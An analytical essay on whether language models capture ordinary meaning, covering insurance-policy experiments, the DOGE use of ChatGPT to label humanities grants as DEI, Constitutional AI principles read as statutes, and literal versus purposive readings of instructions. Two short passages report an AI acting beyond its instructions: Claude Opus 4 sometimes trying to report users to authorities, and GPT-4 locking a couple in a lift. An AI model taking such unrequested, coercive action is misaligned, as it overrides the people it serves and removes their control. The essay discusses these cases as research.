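The test is also a little harsh, because 30 people are a small panel. If 60 per cent of the public would say that a policy covers a loss, about one in ten random panels of 30 will have a majority that says it doesn't. Some of GPT-4's errors may therefore be cases where the panel's majority differed from the public's. It would be best to compare GPT-4 with a second panel of 30, since no model can be expected to predict the first panel better than another sample of the public does.

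### What instruction tuning did

The team tested six models from three families, with and without instruction tuning, so the results can be used to examine an earlier claim by Waldon and his colleagues that tuning pulls chatbots away from ordinary language. The table shows how many of the 138 losses each model classified as covered in the plain form, and its best R² across the nine forms. For 84 of the losses, a majority of people said the loss was covered.

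| Model | Covered, before tuning | Covered, after tuning | Best R², before | Best R², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The B in a model's name stands for billions of weights. Tuning made three of the models less likely to find a loss covered and two more likely, and neither a model's size nor the company that made it predicted the direction of the change. An insurer and a policyholder could each find a model whose tuning favoured them.

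Tuning looks better in the R² columns. Before tuning, Llama 8B found 80 losses covered, close to people's 84, but its probabilities had almost no relation to which losses people thought the policies covered. After tuning, it rejected every claim, yet its probabilities tracked people's views somewhat better. Llama 70B's probabilities improved a great deal. Tuning seems to have often made the probabilities more informative while shifting the point at which "no" turned into "yes", and a judge who sees only the final word can't correct for that shift. These results don't fit well with the fear that tuning destroys a model's sense of ordinary usage.

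### The same score, read two ways

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, got nearly the same accuracy from GPT-4 but drew a much more hopeful conclusion. He used 180 real cases in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text. Most involved a linguistic canon, a rule of thumb for reading legal language. The canon *ejusdem generis*, for example, limits a general word at the end of a list to things like the ones before it, so "gin, rum and other beverages" might leave out orange juice.

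Martínez gave the disputed words and the facts to 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 laypeople. On average, 75 to 80 per cent of them chose the same reading. He then compared the majority readings with the courts' decisions and several models' answers.

| Who or what gave the answer | Matched the lay majority |
|---|---|
| The court | 139 of 180 cases (77%) |
| GPT-4 | 140 of 180 cases (78%) |
| GPT-4, where laypeople had a clear majority | 131 of 157 cases (83%) |

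Purushothama and colleagues think an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of consulting the model. They describe Martínez's results as broadly compatible with theirs, and argue that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Martínez thinks a model that matches ordinary readers' judgments as well as the courts do can usefully supplement dictionaries and canons, though not replace the judge.

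The two 83 per cent figures measure slightly different things. One includes all the scenarios but adjusts the cut-off, while the other uses GPT-4's actual answers but leaves out the closest cases. The two sides disagree mainly because they judge the number by different standards. It is poor for a tool that is supposed to settle hard cases, but normal compared with what courts already do. Martínez also asked people to predict what most laypeople would say. In the clear cases, laypeople were right 67 per cent of the time and lawyers 56 per cent, while GPT-4, given a similar prediction task, was right 79 per cent of the time.

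But equal accuracy doesn't show that a second opinion helps. Each case had two possible readings, so whenever the court and GPT-4 disagreed, one of them matched the lay majority and the other didn't. Call the number of cases that only the court got right *j*, and the number that only GPT-4 got right *m*. Both were right in the rest of their totals, so

139 − j = 140 − m, and m = j + 1.

When the court and GPT-4 disagreed, each was right about half the time. Disagreement would be a good reason for a judge to be less confident, but it wouldn't show which reading to adopt. Agreement would be reassuring only to the extent that the court and GPT-4 make different mistakes. There is some sign that they do, because GPT-4 often sided with ordinary readers in *ejusdem generis* cases, where the courts did badly.

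Martínez also found more effective ways to prompt the models. Repeating a yes-or-no question was nearly useless for measuring public disagreement, because the models gave the same answer about 97 per cent of the time. Asking what percentage of laypeople would say yes cut the error roughly in half, although this had failed when Engel and McAdams tried it with GPT-3.5 and the word "vehicle". Adding two to eighteen other disputes to the prompt, with percentages from real surveys, reduced the error further.

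These results support using a tested prompt. They don't resolve Purushothama and colleagues' point about wording, because in his main comparison Martínez gave the models the same yes-or-no text that people had read and didn't vary it systematically. His cases also came from opinions in which a judge had called the meaning plain, and disputes that courts consider ambiguous might be harder to predict.

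Both sets of materials could have been in the models' training data. Purushothama and colleagues can't rule this out, because the human answers had been public since 2023. Martínez asked the models to name each case, and they failed in 90 to 95 per cent of trials. Leaving out the cases they named correctly made little difference to the results. That is reasonable evidence against simple memorisation, though a model can learn something from an opinion without being able to name the case.

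### Newer models

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the open models in the nine-form experiment were small or had little training after pretraining. The team chose them partly to test Newsom's idea that a huge amount of training text is enough. Martínez tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and o3, and later added some from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all of these in everyday use, so the percentages above are not estimates of what a judge would get from a chatbot at the end of 2026.

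The most relevant follow-up is *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), by Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human judgments on similar insurance scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in wording, though over a smaller set of question forms, and its answers still did not correlate well enough with people's judgments.

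If that holds up, a model that reasons through the question is less likely to be thrown off by a "not" or a reversed list of options, but it may consistently arrive at a reading that most people don't share. Martínez had found something similar, since the reasoning models he tried were no better than GPT-4 at matching laypeople. A policyholder reading a definition after a flood probably doesn't reason through it in many careful steps, and fair notice in law concerns what that person would understand.

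Other recent tests of reasoning models had similar results, but they used tasks further from ordinary meaning. Wardas's *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (2026) reports that reasoning models did worse at classifying clauses in German employment contracts. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports that 19 models, some of them reasoning models, labelled fewer than 70 per cent of constitutional arguments correctly and were heavily influenced by logically irrelevant features of the arguments. The correct labels were based on legal expertise, so a model could fail that test and still predict the public's judgments well.

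The results are better for broad judgments. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel found that models reproduced the direction of several patterns in lay judgment, such as the tendency to hold others to the wording of a contract, but often got their size wrong. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models and people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The answers were broadly similar, but the models' answers varied less and seemed to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher than a randomly chosen human one 94 per cent of the time.

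Only four of the 25 questions showed such an extreme difference, and judging what is reasonable is different from judging what a word means. Still, a bias towards corporations would matter a good deal in insurance disputes, where one side is nearly always a corporation, and a judge couldn't remove it by repeating the question.

### The reliability gap and the epistemic gap

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, calls the two problems that these experiments measure the reliability gap and the epistemic gap. The reliability gap is the lack of evidence that a method gives consistent results when irrelevant details change. The paper compares this problem to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The epistemic gap is the lack of evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to, which even a flawlessly conducted survey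 can fail to do.

Their best example of the first gap is another insurance dispute. After Hurricane Katrina, courts had to decide whether "flood" in a policy included floods with human causes. Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings from ten models to measure how close the policy's wording was to various natural and man-made causes. They found the two kinds mixed together, which suggested that the cause didn't matter much to the meaning. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein repeated the analysis with the same data, but changed the point from which they measured distance, the way they rescaled the results, or both. One change weakened the finding, the other made it fail a check with unrelated words, and the two together reversed it. Arbel and Hoffman's settings were reasonable, but they hadn't said that these were choices, and a judge couldn't tell from the finished chart.

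The second gap is easy to miss when a model produces a number. In a dispute about burglary cover, ChatGPT wrote that policyholders were 90 per cent likely to expect payment. It generated that figure as text that fitted the question. Like the 95 per cent in the prenuptial case, the figure does not measure a share of English speakers, and experiments are needed to show that it predicts one.

*Generative Gap Filling* replies that lawyers can at least measure a model's uncertainty and so decide when to trust it. That is true of the variation in its answers across prompts. But GPT-4's probabilities exaggerated public agreement in the insurance scenarios, so lawyers would need to correct them against human answers before using them to judge when the model is reliable.

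Always using the same model and prompt would be an easy way to close the reliability gap. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein object that every such arbitrary choice widens the epistemic gap, because nothing connects the chosen settings to what people mean. The objection is much weaker if researchers choose the settings by comparing the model's answers with people's. GPT-4 matched the public best with the plain yes-or-no prompt, which is a good reason to prefer that prompt, provided it does as well on disputes that weren't used to select it.

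They would accept AI output as evidence only after experimental validation and adversarial testing, in which opponents try to make the method fail. They look to trademark surveys and corpus linguistics for comparison. For an insurance tool, that would mean fixing the model, settings and prompt in advance, then testing them on new disputes whose human answers have never been online. The testers should reword each dispute several ways, check with people that the meaning hasn't changed, and compare the tool's errors with those of a second human panel. Lawyers for insurers and for policyholders could then look for irrelevant details, like the names Mark and Jennie, that change the verdict.

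This would be a big project. If a tool is right about 83 per cent of the time, a test on 138 disputes leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Reducing that to three points would take about 600 disputes, or 18,000 judgments if 30 people judged each one. Researchers would also have to start again whenever a company replaced its model, as OpenAI had already done with the one Arbel and Hoffman used. An open model would remain available, but the best one in the nine-form experiment matched people less well than GPT-4 did.

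## Open-ended terms in instructions to models

Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means decide for themselves how to use the answer. But when people give a model instructions that contain open-ended terms, such as to avoid "harmful" answers or to pick out everything "related to" a topic, the model has to interpret those terms before it can act. The person who gave the instructions may never find out which interpretation it used.

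### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes and grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the agency's leaders and began looking for grants to cancel. By early April they had cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

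In May 2026 Colleen McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, held the grant cancellations unconstitutional in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her ruling describes how Fox and Cavanaugh chose the grants. NEH staff had already rated grants made under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI and the other subjects in Trump's orders. Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he turned to those marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT a short description of each and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer "factually" in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

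The question was broader than the policy behind it. Trump had ordered agencies to identify grantees with funding to provide or advance DEI programmes, and NEH staff had rated how far each grant promoted DEI. A history book can relate to DEI without promoting it. "Relate to" usually implies some minimum degree of connection, which a reader works out from context, but adding "at all" lowers that minimum to almost nothing.

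ChatGPT's sense of "DEI" also mattered, and its explanations give some idea of what that sense was.

| Grant | ChatGPT's explanation for "Yes" | Apparent link to DEI |
|---|---|---|
| Film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" | The race of the people in it |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans | It recognises their "contributions and experiences" | Their ethnicity |
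| Whaling museum pavilion | It offers an "inclusive and impactful experience" | The word "inclusive" in the description |
| Digital copies of old medical flap books | It is "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" | A word that ChatGPT seems to have supplied |
| Edition of the laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" | None given |
| History of the plastics industry's influence on cities | The industry influenced city officials, "#DEI" | None given |

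The breadth of "relate at all" probably accounts for the whaling museum, since a shared word is a kind of connection. It doesn't explain why the Chinese American veterans got a "Yes" when a similar project for veterans in West Texas got a "No". Fox asked the same question about both, so the difference came from what ChatGPT counted as DEI. A minority group in the description seems to have been enough. McMahon found hundreds of explanations that rested only on race, sex or a similar characteristic, which is a broad sense of DEI. One dictionary definition she quotes describes DEI as values, policies and practices for treating the members of a group fairly, and a film about a massacre is none of these. The last two answers in the table look like mistakes that neither a broad question nor a broad sense of DEI can explain.

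The judge chose these examples to make her points, so they can't show how often each kind of answer occurred. An experiment could separate the causes by rerunning the same descriptions with "relate at all" and then with "is its main purpose to promote", each time with and without a definition of DEI. If the answer for the whaling museum changed with the verb, but the answer for the Colfax film changed only when the definition was added, then the verb would explain the first answer and the missing definition the second. Fox used one wording throughout, though the insurance experiments show how much a change of wording can matter.

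The answers also gave the verdict before the explanation. A chatbot produces text in order, so unless it reasons first, an explanation that comes after "Yes." cannot have helped it reach that verdict. Fox nevertheless copied the explanations into his spreadsheets as each grant's "DEI Rationale". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is possible, but ChatGPT would have needed access to the earlier requests to notice a pattern, and it did not always supply such reasons, as its answer about the West Texas veterans shows.

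ChatGPT also should not be blamed for most of the outcome. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". When lawyers later asked him why the Colfax film was DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race". ChatGPT's reading was therefore close to his own.

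Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, read the term more narrowly. He did not think the Colfax film or a project to digitise African American newspapers was DEI. Nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Officials working for the same president thus disagreed about what his term "DEI" covered, and the column of one-word verdicts did not show the disagreement.

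A narrower prompt would not have prevented every cancellation. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and McMahon attributes 1,057 of the cancellations to the DEI label alone. She found that the officials also targeted grants simply because the Biden administration had made them.

### Who was responsible for the reading

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, holding that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official acts, they become the government's classifications. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own. The government could not point to one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

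In AI, a model's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it is meant to follow. A principal who leaves a word undefined and then acts on the model's reading is responsible for that reading, so Fox's ignorance of how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI" was no defence.

Under this approach, the court did not have to decide what "DEI" ordinarily means. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because officials made them over a disfavoured viewpoint they perceived in the grants, even if they were wrong about some, such as the one involving a whaling museum. The cancellations also violated the guarantee of equal protection, because the explanations used race, religion and sex as criteria and Fox had endorsed that reasoning. The third ground was that Congress had never given DOGE any power over the grants, so the cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified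 every project correctly.

The judge ordered the government to rescind its termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

The main lesson Ascher (2026) draws in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* is that a language model is a tool, and that agencies go wrong when they treat it as a decision-maker or a source of authority. He overstates ChatGPT's role when he says that all of the more than 1,400 cancellations were based on its outputs. But he rightly notes that courts rarely see an official's discriminatory reasons in writing, whereas here the prompt and the answers recorded them for each grant. An official who applied the same sense of DEI in his head would have left much less evidence.

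A case would be harder if an agency defined its term carefully, checked a sample of the answers and still acted on a few that departed from the definition. The judge's rule about adopted classifications seems to cover those answers too, but the agency's instructions would be evidence against any claim that it meant to discriminate.

### Principles as statutes

Fox wrote his question for one job, but AI developers write principles to guide a model in every conversation, often using words as open as "harmful" or "ethical". In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developers first write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model responds to a request, criticises its own response using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The developers train a new model on the rewritten responses. This model then produces pairs of responses, and a model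 judges which one fits a principle better. The developers use those judgments in a further round of training. A model therefore has to interpret the principles in both stages, and its interpretation affects how the finished model behaves.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) treats the principles as statutes. Writing them corresponds to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and adjusting the model's weights to enforcement. A model that has to apply "choose the response that is less risky for humanity in the long run" has no precedents, no record of debates about the principle and no higher court to correct it, all of which judges have when a statute is unclear. It also cannot strike the principle down, as judges can with a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone.

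The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, can support opposite decisions. In a demonstration, the team told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Asimov's laws. The model learned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and that a couple who seemed unaware of this wanted to go to the lobby. It locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later, when told that time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there now seemed likely to do more harm.

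Open-ended terms also make it hard to tell whether two principles conflict. When Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, one proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that it "should not be trained with the principles of DEI". He et al. list these as an overt conflict. They do conflict if DEI means accepting everyone, but someone who takes it to mean hiring quotas could consistently support both.

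### How often the judge models disagreed

The team took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Those models now follow newer guidance. The team used five open models as judges, two from the Qwen family, two from Gemma and one from Llama. They drew 5,000 conversations at random from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. For each conversation, every judge decided whether the response complied with a given principle.

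They tried all 56 principles on 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the principles, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in over 85 per cent. One of the two required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The other required it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

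Those figures count a single dissent as disagreement, which makes them sensitive to small differences between the judges. If five independent judges each found 90 per cent of responses compliant, at least one would dissent in

1 − (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.41

of the conversations. One very strict judge on an otherwise lenient panel could push the figure close to 100 per cent, even if no single conversation was hard to classify.

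A more serious difficulty is that He and colleagues reworded Anthropic's principles. The originals were for choosing the better of two responses, for example the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". The reworded versions set a requirement for a single response, which "must support and encourage freedom". If a user asks how to sort a spreadsheet and gets a correct answer, one judge may say the answer does not "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" because it never mentions equality, and another may say it does because nothing in it conflicts with equality. The judges can agree about what equality is and still disagree about how to apply a principle that has no bearing on spreadsheets. A random sample of chatbot conversations probably contains many like this. The 85 per cent figures are therefore poor estimates of how often judges would disagree in Constitutional AI,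 where they compare two responses, or of how contested words like "equality" are.

### Two ways to reduce the disagreement

The first remedy was to give the judges instructions for interpreting the principles, without changing the principles themselves. The team wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on legal practice. A "narrow" strategy resembled textualism, a "broad" one resembled purposivism, and the other ten came from more specific rules for reading statutes. All five judges had to use the same strategy. The team tested this on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement, using all 5,000 conversations.

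They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of judges giving each verdict. Entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

For each of the five principles, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no guidance. Strategies helped more with some principles than with others. Many reduced disagreement about a principle against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for "humanity's benefit".

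Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can increase disagreement, although He and colleagues reason that it can only reduce it. If nine strategies out of ten lead to "complies" and the tenth does not, the entropy is 0.47, but allowing only the tenth and one of the others raises it to 1. Requiring a single strategy guarantees agreement only if every judge applies it the same way. The models did not, and human judges don't either, as the split between two textualists in *Muscarello* showed.

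The team also tested how the models interpret principles by default. They took the conversations in which the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict matched the one the judge gave without guidance. All five judges leaned towards broad readings on average. But most gave a narrow reading to a principle about being ethical and avoiding toxicity and racism, and a broad reading to one about minimising existential risks to humanity. A developer who knows that a model usually reads broadly still can't predict how it will read a particular principle.

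The second remedy was to redraft the principles. The team had one judge model apply each of the 12 strategies, as a stand-in for 12 different interpreters. A smaller model proposed ten new versions of a principle at a time, and the software kept the one with the lowest entropy, repeating this until the gains became very small. In another version, the team trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and a penalty for changing too much of the text. They tested the results on the 5,000 conversations, using the five principles on which the strategies had disagreed most.

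| Subject of the principle | Original: a response must… | Redraft: a response must… | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family, property and similar interests | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "respect the right" to them | not contain content that "violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
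| Threats to humanity | "minimize overall threats" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize long-term risks" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is 0.41, so the worst principle drew about one dissent per conversation before redrafting. Redrafting cut the average entropies by 72 to 95 per cent.

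The first three redrafts turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of the improvement. Interpreters can disagree about whether advice on spreadsheets "opposes" torture, but hardly anyone will claim that it condones torture. The redraft removes disputes about conversations unrelated to torture but may do little to settle the difficult ones. The reason the last two principles improved is less obvious. Low entropy shows only that the interpreters agreed, and they might have agreed that nearly every response passes or that nearly every response fails.

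Turning a duty into a prohibition also changes what the principle requires. If a student asks for a neutral account of how Roman slave markets worked, the original principle arguably requires the response to condemn slavery, but the redraft does not. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the redrafts the team selected. He and colleagues acknowledge a subtle shift in the principle about torture, although their discussion swaps the two versions. They also accept that agreement among interpreters does not guarantee that a principle means what its authors intended.

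### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe a problem that would remain even if every judge model agreed. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model processes a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue about and justify such a choice. They count vagueness as ambiguity but exclude cases where context makes one sense clearly right, as with a bat in an attic. They also accept that a model often has to pick a reading to be useful.

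One of their examples is an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue, to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that arguably qualify, so a librarian who reached it would have had to think about what the law was for. A "yes" or "no" from a chatbot doesn't show that the question required judgment. An employer who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant has the same problem, because the model may rank people by experience when the employer cares more about how well they work with others.

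People and institutions decide what open-ended terms mean all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating models differently. First, one model may answer the same kind of question for millions of people. Second, users tend to take its polished reply as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. Third, a court or a medical body has a known procedure, named authors and some means of appeal, which a model lacks. The third reason is the most persuasive, and the argument depends largely on it, because a dictionary also reaches millions of people who rarely argue with it.

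Most of the harms they list are possibilities, which they support with examples and analogies instead of measurements. For instance, they expect that people who routinely leave such questions to models may become less tolerant of uncertainty.

The humanities grants fit the description well. McDonald and Fox had a real disagreement about DEI, which the answer "Yes." concealed. But Fox had demanded a one-word verdict and left room for perhaps twenty words of explanation, so even a model inclined to set out several senses of "DEI" could hardly have done so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise that users sometimes make the model choose a single sense.

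### Whether disagreement is a fault

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreements among the panel of judge models as noise. They argue that when judges disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85 per cent of cases, the principle is leaving the model a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Redrafting the principle until the disagreement disappears only hides that choice. They would be more worried if all the models agreed, because that would suggest that only one reading was correct.

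Agreement between models proves little, since models trained on much the same text may share a reading for that reason alone. In one example from other work, models told to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups, although those differences matter on some views of fairness.

However, the 85 per cent figure only weakly supports their argument, because much of the disagreement may have been about what to do with a principle irrelevant to the conversation, rather than about which defensible moral position to take.

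The case for reducing disagreement is strongest in training. If the judge reads "harm" as physical injury in one example and includes hurt feelings in the next, the model learns from contradictory signals, and nobody can predict how it will treat a new case. Each user still gets only one reading, chosen more or less by accident, so the inconsistency does little for pluralism. He and colleagues don't want to remove all ambiguity. They accept that a broad standard can adapt to cases its drafters never imagined, but they think it is risky without courts or similar institutions to constrain its interpretation. A clearly drafted principle is also easier to criticise. Someone who thinks a model should condemn slavery when it describes a slave market can object more easily to "not promote or condone" than to "be ethical".

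The case for preserving disagreement is that somebody has to make a choice when redrafting a term, and agreement among interpreters is a poor basis for it. The software selected "not promote or condone" because the simulated interpreters agreed about it more often, without any assessment of whether a model ought to voice opposition to slavery. Open terms can also be useful in themselves. Diplomats leave clauses vague so that states with different interests can sign, and in some towns drivers slow down and have fewer accidents when there are fewer road markings, apparently because they have to pay attention to one another. But these benefits come from people noticing the uncertainty and dealing with it, so a vague principle in a training pipeline produces none of them unless a person sees the disagreement.

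The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. A panel of judge models is an easy way to find principles that need attention, and the next step should be to find out why the judges disagree. Developers could first set aside the conversations to which a principle doesn't apply, then ask people to judge a sample of the rest. If people agree with each other but the models don't, the obvious fix is to redraft the principle. If people disagree too, the developers have a real choice to make. They should make it openly and record their reasons, or leave it to the user where that does no harm to others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues care about this second kind of case, and their argument would be much stronger with evidence of how common it is.

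They propose making systems show ambiguity instead of hiding it, through changes to how developers train models, how institutions use them, what the interface displays, and how a model handles a request that leaves too much open. For a borderline case, they suggest that a user may need a short explanation of why it could be decided either way.

Fox could have got something like this from ChatGPT by asking better questions. He might have asked separately whether each project's purpose was to promote DEI policies, whether its subject was a minority group, and whether its description merely used words like "inclusive". The Colfax film would have got a "Yes" only for the second question and the whaling museum only for the third. McDonald could then have seen where he and Fox disagreed. Asking separate questions would not have made the cancellations lawful, because an official who openly used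 the second question as the test would have been selecting grants by race, which the court held unconstitutional.

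## Whether models read their own instructions literally

Fox got labels from ChatGPT and acted on them himself. Companies now also let AI agents, models that can operate software on their own, carry out whole tasks. Suppose a manager at a hire firm tells an agent to delete all "vehicles" from an inventory of vans, cars, canoes and one pedal-powered delivery trike. The agent has to decide what "vehicles" covers, and it may delete the trike before anyone sees how it interpreted the word.

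A literal reading of an instruction follows the conventional meaning of its words, while a purposive reading follows the aim behind them. In experiments so far, models have given weight to both, usually more to the words, though some models are far more literal than others. Most of this evidence is indirect, because researchers asked the models to judge other people's conduct and did not observe the models carrying out instructions.

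### From usage to instructions

The argument for relying on a model's sense of a word starts with pretraining, which exposes the model to a vast number of uses of "vehicle" and so teaches it the conventional sense. The manager speaks the same language and presumably chose the word expecting a competent reader to take it in the usual way. The conventional sense is therefore good evidence of what she wants, and the agent should follow it unless there is evidence that she meant something else.

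A model that learns from usage need not read literally. When a guest in a novel remarks that the room is cold, somebody usually shuts a window. When someone on a forum asks whether anyone knows how to reset a router, the replies explain how. To predict these responses, a model has to learn what the speakers mean. Instruction tuning should add to this, since a chatbot that answered the router question with just "yes" would score poorly for helpfulness.

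The argument works well for vans and less well for the trike. One reason is that this manager may use "vehicle" differently from the average speaker. Her firm may use the word only for things with a number plate, or its booking system may have a vehicle category that includes the trike. Average usage is at least relevant to a statute that binds everyone, because it bears on what the public would understand. For one person's instruction, it is only a substitute for information about that person.

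A model may also say one thing about a word's meaning and apply the word differently when it acts. The same gap between judging words and using them makes a chatbot's definition of "landscaping" hard to trust. An agent might answer that a canoe is not a vehicle, then delete the canoe's record because the database lists it under "vehicles and craft". *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) cites research in which models' judgments of concrete cases sometimes did not correlate with the attitudes they expressed in the abstract. The firm would learn more by running the agent on a copy of the inventory and checking what it deleted than by asking it to define the word.

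Typical cases can also crowd out unusual ones. People write about cars far more than about delivery trikes, so a model has less text to learn from for the cases the manager most needs it to get right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a "loss of residuals" as part of what they call ambiguity collapse. A borderline case gets a definite label, and nobody can see any longer that it was borderline. They contrast this with researchers who, when sorting interview extracts into themes, put awkward ones in a temporary "miscellaneous" pile and return to them later. An agent could likewise set the trike aside as unresolved and return to it later.

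Later training can also shift a model's readings, as it did when tuning led one Llama model to reject every insurance claim. It can even lead a model to act well beyond its instructions. He and colleagues mention a report by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral", although the company had not explicitly programmed it to do so. They suggest that a vague principle, such as preferring whatever is less risky for humanity in the long run, could encourage such paternalistic behaviour, but concede that a causal link is difficult to draw.

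### How an instruction differs from a statute

A statute has hundreds of authors, and He and colleagues point out that ambiguous wording can help it pass, because each legislator can vote for the meaning they prefer. The manager wrote her instruction alone and didn't have to compromise, so if "vehicles" is unclear, she probably just didn't think about the trike. She can still say what she wants done with it, whereas no one can ask the Congress of 1944 what it meant.

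The agent also has her earlier messages. If she wrote ten minutes earlier that the firm had sold its vans, that message is some of the best evidence of what she means, and the agent has no reason to adopt a plain meaning rule that would exclude it. The agent can often ask her, too.

A main reason for following ordinary meaning in law is to give people fair notice. That reason hardly applies here, because nobody else is relying on the manager's message. If she uses "vehicle" in an unusual way and the agent knows it, the agent should follow her usage.

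The other main reason, limiting the interpreter's discretion, does carry over. An agent that tries to serve her purpose may misjudge it, or act on its own idea of what would be good for the firm. If it follows her words, she can at least predict what it will do.

Some instructions are closer to statutes. A company that builds a customer service chatbot writes its instructions once, and the model applies them to thousands of conversations the company didn't foresee. The model usually can't ask the company what it meant, and customers may depend on it to apply the rules consistently, so ordinary meaning matters more there than in a private exchange.

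### GPT-5 and the car accident

Two studies at the University of Chicago give one reason to expect models to apply rules strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment on 31 federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy had influenced the judges a little.

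Their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a different experiment, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

Each judge imagined sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has an open-ended standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes this set-up and says GPT-5 made no errors under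 either the rule or the standard. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech account of the study, gives the overall scores.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| o4-mini | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 |
| 61 federal judges | 52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 |

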